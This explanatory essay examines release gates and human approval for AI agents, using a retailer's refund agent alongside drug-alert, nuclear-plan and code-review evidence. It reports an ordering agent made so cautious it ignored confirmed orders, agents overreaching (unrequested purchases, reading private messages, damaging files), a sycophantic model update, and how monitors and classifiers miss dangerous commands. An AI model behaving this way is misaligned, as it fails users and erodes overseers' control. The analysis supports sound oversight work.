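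**The release now needs more sign-offs.** The retailer may have started requiring two signatures for a new refund limit while the release was being prepared, or a comparison of configurations may have moved the change into a higher severity class. In both cases the agent is the same. Opponents of blocking would warn the author early, keep testing, and hold the release only until the extra signature arrived. Some would let the release go ahead with only a warning if it already had every signature the old rule required. Supporters would block it and make the author resubmit it, because a higher class usually requires more tests too, and the first person to sign approved it on less evidence.

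If a required sign-off has not arrived, both sides would hold the release, but they disagree about what should happen if nobody answers for weeks. Opponents of blocking would eventually let a tightening change through with a warning, while supporters would turn the hold into a block. If an approver reads the proposal and refuses it, both sides would treat the refusal as a block.

GitLab, whose software stores code and runs release pipelines, has settings for most of these outcomes. According to its *Merge request approval policies*, a policy in "enforce" mode stops a change that violates a rule until the required people approve it. GitLab says this mode "blocks" changes, but in the terms used here it holds them. In "warn" mode, an automatic comment lists the violations, and the author can proceed after giving a reason, which GitLab logs. If a security scan has produced no report, GitLab requires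 approval by default, so it treats missing evidence as a reason to wait.

GitLab also suggests using warn mode to try out a policy before enforcing it. A retailer planning to require two signatures could run the rule in warn mode for a month, count the releases it would have delayed, and find out whether enough people were available to sign.

### The case against blocking

A lower refund limit is a decision by the retailer, not a mistake by the agent. By itself, it is not evidence that customers will be harmed.

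Blocking the lower limit can also delay protection against fraud. If fraudsters are collecting 50 refunds of $90 a day, the retailer loses $4,500 for each day that the gate blocks the new limit, or $13,500 if the block lasts from Friday evening to Monday evening.

Blocking the release might also make engineers quicker to override the gate when failures are real. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 refund requests exceed the old limit of $100 and 450 exceed the new limit of $20, so 410 fall between the two. In a set of 200 tests with the same mix of amounts, the agent would fail 82 because it now refers those refunds to an employee instead of paying them. The pass rate would drop from 100% to 59% even if the new limit worked perfectly, and the engineers would have to override the gate to release a change that everyone wanted.

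Hospitals have seen a similar problem with computer alerts about dangerous drug combinations. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important alerts along with unimportant ones. Software gates can also be triggered by harmless conditions. For example, GitLab may require extra approval for a new project merely because nobody has set up its scans yet.

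### Drug warnings, nuclear emergency plans and Chrome extensions

Regulators and software companies have written rules that treat a change differently according to its direction. American drug makers need the FDA's approval before they make most changes to a drug's label. eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* gives an exception known as "changes being effected." A company can start selling the drug with a new label as soon as the FDA receives its application, if new information leads it to do one of the following:

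- add or strengthen a warning;
- add or strengthen an instruction that makes the drug safer to use;
- remove a false or unsupported claim about what the drug does.

A company that learns its painkiller damages the liver can therefore add a warning at once, but it would have to wait for approval to delete the warning later.

The same regulation lets a manufacturer add a quality test that gives more assurance about the drug's purity as soon as the FDA receives its application. To drop a test because an official reference book no longer requires it, the manufacturer must give the FDA 30 days' notice.

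The exception for warnings applies only when the company has evidence that the drug causes the harm, a condition the FDA explained in a rule in the Federal Register (2008). The condition makes sense because a warning about a harm the drug does not cause could lead patients to refuse a treatment they need. Changes to the summary at the top of the label still require approval in advance, even if they strengthen a warning.

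The NRC has a similar rule for nuclear plants' emergency plans, 10 CFR 50.54(q). An operator needs approval in advance for a change that reduces the plan's effectiveness, which the rule defines as reducing the plant's capability to perform an emergency planning function. For any other change, the operator must write and keep an analysis showing that the plan is no less effective and still meets the NRC's standards, and must report the change within 30 days of making it. The rule for security plans also requires advance approval for changes that reduce effectiveness, but gives operators two months to report other changes.

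Under this rule, a plant could add a backup radio for contacting local officials without asking the NRC, but it would probably need approval to cut the number of emergency staff on each shift. It might also need the NRC's approval to make two managers confirm an emergency before anyone phones the local officials. This stricter approval requirement would prevent some false alarms, but it would also slow down the warning in a real accident. The rule depends on how a change affects the plant's ability to respond, and a stricter procedure can reduce that ability.

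Operators have sometimes found it hard to judge whether a change decreases effectiveness. In 2009 the NRC revised its guidance to clarify "decrease in effectiveness," the phrase then in the rule, and to provide a method for evaluating proposed changes (Federal Register (2009)). A proposed rewrite, the NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would drop the distinction between changes that decrease effectiveness and those that don't. Operators would make their changes without prior approval and keep the paperwork for the life of the plant so that inspectors could check it. The distinction is still in the rule, however, and the NRC has also included it in Part 53 (eCFR), a newer set of rules for reactors.

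Google's Chrome browser applies a directional rule to extensions, the small programs that add functions to it. If an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome automatically disables the extension until the user accepts the permission, according to Chrome for Developers' *Permission warning guidelines*. An update that only removes permissions does not disable the extension. A reply in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, a developers' forum thread, explains that Chrome disables an extension only for a warning the user has not seen before. Permission to set alarms has no warning, so a developer can add it without disabling the extension. The reply also says that the exact logic is complex and advises developers to test their updates.

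In *Losing 50000 Chrome Extension Users*, Maddock describes adding a permission to his extension, which worked with a website where people watched videos together. The extension needed the permission to stop Chrome from blocking a pop-up window. He lost users who would not accept it, so he made it optional. Google took 12 hours to approve that second update, and he lost more users while he waited. Chrome's rule for disabling extensions distinguishes updates that loosen permissions from those that tighten them, but Google's review also delayed this tightening update.

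In AI, the EU Code of Practice takes a similar approach by treating models more lightly if they are "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one. AWS does the opposite and puts every guardrail modification in its top tier.

These rules support letting tightening changes through faster, but not unexamined. The drug maker needs evidence, the nuclear operator needs a written analysis, and both have to tell the regulator. The drug rule is also an imperfect comparison because a doctor can still prescribe a drug after its warning becomes stronger, while an agent that has to ask first can't pay a refund until somebody answers.

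### A drug alert that worked too well

Strom and his colleagues tested a much closer equivalent at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but it is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, yet some still prescribed them together. In 2010, the team published a randomized trial of a stricter method, which Strom and Schinnar (2011) summarize in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

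In the alert group, the hospital's computer blocked the second order. The alert was a "nearly hard stop" because a clinician could get around it by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the comparison group, pharmacists went on phoning.

| | Alert | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the group | 985 | 986 |
| Orders that triggered an alert, or would have done | 194 | 148 |
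| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |

After adjusting for differences between clinicians, the researchers found that those who got the alert were 88% less likely to reorder. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The alert also interfered with treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board still ended the trial early. The board had earlier been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether giving the comparison group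 only phone calls was ethical.

Four patients out of 52 is about one in 13, a high rate for a measure meant to protect them. Still, the trial doesn't show that the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers had not established how much bleeding it prevented. The trial would also count it as a success if a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed, as long as the order did not reappear within ten minutes. A retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its new limit only by the number of wrong refunds it stopped.

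Most alerts seem to do better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health reported a benefit. It mentions the Philadelphia trial as an exception, along with an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery that was followed by more infections. Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously," according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. His example of a suitable case was a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

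This trial supports both sides of the argument about release gates. If the hospital had blocked the alert, more patients would have received the dangerous combination. But the researchers found the delays because they looked for them every month, and without that monitoring the hospital might have taken much longer to discover them.

### An ordering agent that ignored "confirm"

An AI agent can also become too cautious. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders and must not place one until the customer explicitly confirms it. After the agent occasionally placed orders without confirmation, its developers made the check too strict. In the period that followed, the agent failed to place about half of the orders that customers confirmed.

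The agent's overall score barely moved. The language model grading the conversations was a poor judge of this agent. In one batch of 100 rounds, it flagged none, although human reviewers found 23 real defects. Only an exhaustive human review uncovered the problem with confirmations.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should test each part of an agent separately, because a fault in one part can have little effect on the average score. To demonstrate this, they broke seven parts of the ordering agent, one at a time, and ran 238 test cases each time. When they disabled the filter that turns away off-topic requests, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 percentage points, but the pass rate for the filter's own tests fell by 36 points.

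None of the seven faults made a safeguard too strict, which is the kind of fault that had hurt customers. The researchers tested one such fault separately by restoring an earlier version of the off-topic filter, which had also turned away questions about what the agent could do. When they ran the tests again, no results changed. The group of tests that should have covered the confirmation check was empty, but their system reported it as "uncovered" instead of giving it a score of 100%.

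The case for blocking the release is strong here because the agent failed to place an order that the customer had explicitly approved. Developers intended the stricter rule, under which the agent would wait for a "confirm" and then place the order. A test of what the agent does after a human approves would have distinguished the intended rule from the broken one, while a gate that blocked every stricter rule would have stopped both.

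### From 80 minutes of review to 15 hours

A new approval step can work correctly and still cause trouble if too few people are available to answer. Suppose the retailer's agent receives 1,000 refund requests a day, somewhat more than in the earlier severity example, with the mix of amounts given above. An employee takes two minutes to review a request.

| Refund limit | Claims an employee must review each day | Time needed |
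|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40 | 80 minutes |
| $20 | 450 | 900 minutes, or 15 hours |

One employee who reviewed claims for eight hours without doing anything else could finish 240. The other 210 would wait until the next day, when another 450 would arrive. After five days the backlog would be 1,050 claims, more than four days' work for that employee. Two employees working without breaks could just about keep up.

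The lower limit could also weaken the check on larger claims, where a mistake costs most. The 40 claims above $100 used to make up the whole queue, but they would now be less than a tenth of it, and reviewers tend to become less attentive as the queue grows.

The extra reviews are worth their cost only if they stop enough bad claims. The 410 additional reviews take 13 hours and 40 minutes a day, which costs about $340 at $25 an hour. Suppose the average claim between $20 and $100 is for $50, and employees should refuse 2% of these claims. If employees caught every bad claim, they would save the retailer $410 a day. If they missed more than about one in six, the reviews would cost more than they saved. During a wave of fraud, when perhaps 10% of these claims are bad, the possible saving rises to $2,050 a day, which makes the lower limit much easier to justify.

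The retailer can estimate the load before the release, without running the agent, by applying the new limit to last month's claims and counting how many would have gone to an employee. If there are more than the staff can handle, it is reasonable to hold the release while the retailer finds more reviewers or a different limit. With a limit of $50, for example, perhaps 150 claims a day would need review, which would take five hours.

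The estimate should also cover the hours when nobody is working. Most refunds can wait until morning, but an agent that reorders medicine for a hospital could not.

### Loosening changes inside a tightening release

If tightening changes get through the gate more easily, people have a reason to describe their changes as tightening. They may also describe a change that way honestly because they overlooked part of it.

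Suppose a release lowers the limit above which refunds need an employee's approval from $100 to $20. To reduce employees' work, it also lets one approval cover all of a customer's claims for the rest of the day. If an employee approves a $25 refund in the morning, a $400 claim from the same customer that afternoon is paid without review. Under the old rules, an employee would have reviewed the $400 claim. The release might be titled "stricter refund approval," even though employees would review more small claims but fewer large ones.

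Another release might add an approval step but treat a claim as approved if no one responds within ten minutes. This is stricter when the queue is short, but with a backlog of 1,050 claims, the agent would pay nearly all of them without review.

The gate can handle this by allowing the easier route only when every difference in a release tightens approval. If any difference loosens approval or is unclear, the retailer can split the release so that the stricter part goes ahead while the rest gets a full review. In the first example, the $20 limit could go out alone if the retailer had enough reviewers, and the rule about repeated claims would wait for that review.

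GitLab uses a narrow version of this test for its own security checks. If a proposed change removes a scan that the policy requires, the change needs an additional approval, so an author can't avoid a bad result by deleting the scan that would produce it. Adding a scan does not trigger this requirement.

### Tests that fail because the agent now asks first

An old test may require the agent to pay a valid $60 refund without asking a human. If the retailer deleted the test, it would no longer know whether customers get their refunds. If it instead counted any question to a human as a pass, an agent that asked about everything and paid nothing would get a perfect score.

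A better test has three possible results for the first step: the agent acted, it asked, or it did something else. The approved configuration determines which is correct. For a valid refund of $60, the correct result is "acted" under the old limit and "asked" under the new one. The test then continues with the employee's answer:

1. If the employee approves, the agent should pay $60, once.
2. If the employee refuses, it should pay nothing and tell the customer.
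3. If nobody answers, it should pay nothing and should not claim that the money is on its way.

The ordering agent needed the first of these tests. The retailer should also try amounts around the new limit, such as $19.99, $20 and $20.01, since people often disagree about whether a limit includes the number itself.

The retailer can check the revised test by running it on both versions. The current version should fail because it pays $60 without asking, and the new version should pass. Someone other than the author of the change should approve the new expectation, because anyone who can rewrite a test can make a real regression look intended. Zhang and colleagues point out a related danger with any recorded baseline. Their tests detect changes from current behavior but don't check whether that behavior was right, so a mistake in the baseline becomes part of the standard.

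Sometimes the agent starts to ask for approval more often although nobody has changed the rules. Suppose the retailer installs the new model version (b), keeps the $100 limit, and finds that the agent now refers 8% of smaller claims to an employee. With 960 such claims a day, employees have about 77 more reviews to do, which take two and a half hours. Since nobody chose to spend employees' time this way, the change is a regression, and the gate should treat it like any other drop in quality, with a threshold for how much is acceptable. These referrals would be fine if the claims were suspicious and the agent's instructions told it to refer suspicious claims.

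### Which outcome for which finding?

The last column of this table gives the outcome that the evidence above best supports. The table assumes that the release has passed its other tests.

| Finding | Against blocking | For blocking | Best-supported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks more often, as approved, and the staff can cope | Warn | Hold for a full review | Warn, and monitor delays after release |
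| The agent asks more often, and the staff can't cope or nobody has checked | Warn | Block | Hold |
| An old test fails only because the agent now asks first | Warn | Block | Hold until the revised test passes, then warn |
| The agent asks when no rule tells it to | Warn | Block | Block above a set threshold, otherwise warn |
| The agent does not act after a human approves | Block | Block | Block |
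| The release also contains a loosening change | Hold that part | Block the whole release | Hold, and split the release if possible |
| The release now needs more sign-offs | Warn early, hold if one is missing | Block and resubmit | Hold until the signatures and any extra tests arrive |
| A required sign-off has not arrived | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| An approver refuses | Block | Block | Block |

The two sides still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. In the second row, opponents of blocking would let the lower limit go live unless somebody showed that it would overload the staff, while supporters would want the author to show that it wouldn't. The nuclear rule matches the supporters' position, since the operator must complete its analysis before it makes the change. But the operator does the analysis itself and doesn't have to wait for the NRC to agree. The retailer could likewise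 require a load estimate from the author without requiring another signature.

They also disagree about how bad a delay is compared with a wrong action. Waiting two days for $60 annoys a customer, but a retailer that pays $60 to a fraudster has probably lost the money, so most people would accept some waiting. In the Philadelphia trial, the ethics board decided that a few days without the right drug was serious enough to end the experiment, even though nobody had found lasting harm. A board that gave more weight to bleeding might have kept the alert and made it easier to override.

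A staged rollout would narrow the disagreement but not settle it. The retailer could apply the $20 limit to 5% of customers for a week and measure how long they waited. At the same rates, this would add about 20 reviews a day. Supporters of blocking would get evidence from real use before most customers were affected. Opponents would object that, if the new limit was meant to prevent fraud, the other 95% of accounts would remain exposed to it for another week.

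## Do human approvals catch bad changes?

The $20 refund limit is worth having only if the employees who review the extra claims notice most of the bad ones. Similarly, a manager's approval of a new model version protects customers only if the manager would refuse a bad one.

### Approval boards and failed changes

Many large companies send important software changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a research program that surveys software professionals, has looked at whether this helps. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) draws on more than 31,000 responses over six years, but its newest questions about approval went only to that year's respondents, of whom there were almost 1,000. They answered four questions about the main application they worked on:

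- how often their organization releases changes;
- how long finished code takes to go live;
- how long it takes to restore service after an incident;
- what percentage of changes degrade the service and need a fix.

DORA used the answers to sort teams into four groups, from elite to low performers. Respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim had reported much the same from earlier surveys and concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all."

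The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approvals than it seems. Two of the four measures concern speed, so the delay from approval alone could push a company toward the lowest group. That group was also small, at 12% of teams, or roughly 120 respondents.

The lack of a link between boards and failed changes matters more, but it does not show that a company could safely remove its board. Suppose some companies have old, fragile systems on which 8% of proposed changes would fail, and their boards stop a quarter of those. Other companies have sturdier systems and no boards, and 6% of their changes fail. Both groups have a failure rate of about 6%, so a survey would find no link between boards and failures. Yet if the first group abolished its boards, its failures would rise by a third.

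Comparing incident rates between changes that received more and less scrutiny can be misleading. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analyzed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, although firms generally examined major changes more closely. The extra scrutiny probably didn't cause the extra incidents. People from the firms blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces.

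DORA's measure of failure is also coarse. Respondents estimated it themselves, and the median answer for three of the four groups was the same range, 0–15%. A company whose board cut its failure rate from 12% to 6% would stay in that range. A ten-minute slowdown also counts the same as a two-day outage, so the measure can't show whether boards prevent rare disasters.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends having a colleague review each change during development, adding automated tests and monitoring, and giving high-risk changes extra scrutiny. It does not recommend doing without approval, so abolishing a change approval board without adopting any of these practices would go beyond its advice.

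The FCA found that the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms they rejected nothing all year. A board that rejects nothing may still do some good, since people might fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. The FCA suggested that many boards coordinate changes more than they inspect them. It also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents, and that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better.

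Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a separate survey, also found no correlation between sending every change to a board and the failure rate. It found a strong correlation between "effective" change management and system availability, but this is partly circular, because people whose systems rarely fail are likely to describe their change management as effective.

### What do reviewers notice in code?

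Review by a colleague has its own weaknesses. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change that contained two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe method of encryption. Some participants received no special instructions. Others were asked to focus on security, and some of these also received either a general security checklist or a short one written for that change.

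Reviewers who were asked to look for security problems were eight times more likely to find the flaws than those who were not. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve the result, even when the checklist matched the flaws exactly. Many of the reviewers who were not asked could presumably have recognized the flaws but were not looking for them.

The retailer can apply this result by replacing a general question on its approval form, such as "Do you approve this release?", with one about a particular danger, such as "Could this change let the agent pay a refund that an employee should have seen?" But a reviewer who concentrates on refunds may overlook a privacy problem, and the experiment did not test whether a specific question makes reviewers miss other problems.

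*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that only about 1% of comments in ordinary reviews concern security. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites studies, including one at Microsoft, in which reviewers mostly corrected style, suggested small improvements and asked what the code was for. These comments can make a program easier to maintain, and reviewers learn how it works, but at a release gate, someone needs to find the faults that would harm users.

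Reviewers also give each file less attention when a change is large. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 multi-file changes to open-source projects. Each additional file in a change reduced a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, but this could be because reviewers comment most on difficult code, which would have had more bugs anyway. An earlier experiment cited in the paper avoids this problem, and its 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file on the screen than in the last.

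AI tools have increased the number of changes that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and a larger share of approvals came without a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human comments in public code repositories, many of which belong to AI developers.

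At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. One possible explanation is that human comments had never prevented many of these failures. Another is that automated reviewers, which by then covered more changes than people did, made up for the reduced human attention. A third is that some faults had not yet been discovered.

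### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had several outages, one of which kept customers from checking out. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, had told staff about a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for their AI-assisted changes. Some outlets repeated the rule as fact, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

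In a public statement, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

Other reports describe a broader tightening. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The *Financial Times* reported that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document before the meeting about the outages. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites a *Business Insider* report that the measures were temporary and covered about 335 systems.

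The *Business Insider* report and Amazon's denial could both be true, because extra checks on critical systems are different from senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon has acknowledged another requirement, "mandatory peer review for production access," which it said it introduced after an earlier incident at AWS. None of these accounts gives failure rates before and after a new approval rule, so they don't show whether senior sign-off works.

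### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Run-time approval is easier to study, because a researcher can insert a bad request and see whether the person refuses it. The largest such experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code, which regularly asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Approving the request did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

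The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action without asking the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. The full results from the published counts were as follows.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
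| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows that the testers would have added little as a backup. If they had reviewed only what the classifier allowed, they would have caught six of its 116 misses, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, although testers who got through more requests may also have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, since testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

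The experiment has several limits:

- The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. An engineer who could lose a real database might read more carefully.
- Each decision concerned a single command. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people who approve whole releases.
- Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer reported blocks in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests that the classifier lets most work through.
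- Anthropic sells the product and was about to make auto mode the default for many customers.

Evidence from real use points in the same direction. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

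### Why did people do better in other experiments?

Some approval requests are hard to judge even for an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and attributes 31 of them partly to requests that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

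A harmless-looking step can also complete a forbidden task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and, several steps later, asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the agent has permission to send email, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

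The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one version and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
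| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers made better decisions when the screen showed more information, but they also took about twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test, the researchers' automated monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

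In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

For another group, a model screened the actions first. It let eight legitimate ones through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. Still, the seven actions went ahead nearly half the time because the model's only response was to ask a person.

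People caught bad requests at a far higher rate in these two experiments than in Anthropic's, which may be partly because bad requests were more common. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, as were 39% in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers met only one bad request in a whole session. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and screens, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rarity. But bad requests are usually rare in real work too, so the higher detection rates are a doubtful guide to how well an employee would do.

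Even at the higher catch rates, the retailer's reviews would normally lose money. If employees caught 60% of the bad claims between $20 and $100, the reviews would save about $246 a day and cost about $340. During a wave of fraud, when 10% of these claims are bad, the same catch rate would save $1,230 a day. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the reviews would save $279 a day during the wave and still lose money.

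To find out which figure applies to its own staff, the retailer could slip 100 invented bad claims into the queue over a month, block payment on them, and count how many the employees refuse.

### People reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. This suggests that people engage more with large, infrequent decisions. A plan describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language, while the user can still easily change direction. Requests to run commands interrupt the work, and the commands can be hard to read and are usually safe.

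A high rejection rate doesn't show that users catch most dangers, though, because they may reject a plan only to get a different design or a shorter document. The 3% figure could be appropriate if about 97% of commands were safe. Measuring what people miss requires an experiment with known dangers, like the one with the testers. Users also can't tell from a plan what the agent will do if something unexpected happens halfway through.

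Like plan approvals, release approvals are less frequent than command approvals and concern larger decisions, so a release manager may pay more attention than someone answering the fiftieth request of the day. But the boards in the FCA's sample also made large decisions, and they approved more than nine in ten changes. A release manager who signs 30 releases a week might soon give each one as little attention as people give individual commands.

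### Which decisions suit a person?

People are most useful for deciding what the company wants. Tests can't determine whether the retailer should accept the risk of mistaken $500 refunds in exchange for faster service, or whether its agent should edit customer records at all. A manager should make these decisions, preferably one change at a time. The approval screen should show the practical effect, such as how many of last month's claims the agent would have paid without an employee. DORA also sees a continuing role for boards in decisions that trade business risk against speed.

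Automated checks suit decisions that recur many times a day and have a definable wrong answer. The retailer can have software stop refunds above the limit, replies that contain another customer's address, and releases that switch off a required log. If the answer is clearly no, the check should block the action instead of asking an employee, who may approve it. Automated checks also have gaps. Anthropic's classifier allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and an attacker who finds such a gap can use it repeatedly. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

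A staged rollout is the better safeguard when neither a reviewer nor a test can predict how a change will behave. A manager learns very little from a new model's version number, and even a reworded greeting can have side effects. Releasing the change to a few customers first can reveal such faults, provided the retailer measures something that would show them. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good partly because it relied on users' ratings. A rollout is a poor way to discover harm that the retailer can't undo, such as a leaked address, because some customers will have suffered it before the retailer finds out.

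The $500 refund limit needs a manager to decide whether the business wants it, software outside the agent to enforce it, and a trial with 5% of customers to test whether people start making larger false claims.

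## When do people comply with a gate, and when do they route around it?

A manager can refuse a bad change only if it reaches the gate. At xAI, an edit to Grok's instructions bypassed review. People who route around a gate usually want to finish a job that the gate makes slower or sometimes impossible, and they rarely mean harm.

### What complying costs

A simple model compares two costs. A person complies with a gate if

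p × F + H > C

Here p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. H is the harm the person expects a bypass to cause, and C is the delay and effort of complying.

Suppose one of the retailer's engineers wants to change a sentence in the refund agent's instructions. The gate would take her three hours, but she can paste the sentence into the live system almost at once. She thinks she has a 5% chance of being caught and would work 20 extra hours to avoid a reprimand, so the penalty counts as one hour. She also sees a 1% chance that the edit will go wrong and take her 50 hours to repair, which counts as half an hour. She expects to lose less time by bypassing the gate (1.5 hours) than by complying (three hours), so she bypasses it.

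The retailer could change her decision by raising the chance of detection to 15%, which would bring the expected time lost to a bypass to 3.5 hours. It could also shorten the gate to one hour, which has the advantage of saving people who already comply a total of 200 hours of waiting over 100 edits a month.

H is only the harm the engineer foresees, so she will put it at zero if she thinks of the edit as a matter of style. She may also leave out losses that fall on customers. There is no penalty if the rules permit the bypass. If she can't do the job while complying, C is the loss from leaving it undone, which may be greater than any penalty the retailer would impose.

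### The compliance budget

The model treats each decision separately, but earlier demands may also affect compliance. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their reasons depended largely on the personal burdens and benefits they expected from complying. They tolerated demands up to a point, then complied less. The researchers concluded that an organization should treat this willingness to comply as a limited budget and use it for the rules that matter most.

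If they are right, the retailer's full review of every new greeting not only delays the greeting but also leaves the engineer less willing to wait when she next changes a refund limit. Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a budget exists, but they can't measure its size or show how quickly it recovers. Studies of hospitals and factories have much more data on what people do when a safety check gets in their way.

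### Barcode checks on hospital medicines

In many hospitals, a nurse scans a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The computer raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match the order.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied barcode checks on medication at five American hospitals. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analyzed a month of computer records covering 307,698 doses, and found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts and doorframes or wore them on their belts, so they could scan them without going to the bedside. Others carried medicines for several patients at once, or muted the alarm so it would not wake anyone.

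Nurses overrode the medicine barcode check for 10.3% of doses. They gave an unspecified scanning failure as the reason for 24,620 of the 31,772 overrides, and a missing or unreadable barcode for about 5,000. Sometimes a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. Nurses also overrode the wristband check 6,035 times, and in 60% of these cases the patient had no readable wristband. They blamed a scanning procedure that was slower or harder than the alternatives for only 35 of the medicine overrides. People may be reluctant to give that reason, but the number of failed scans shows that nurses often could not comply.

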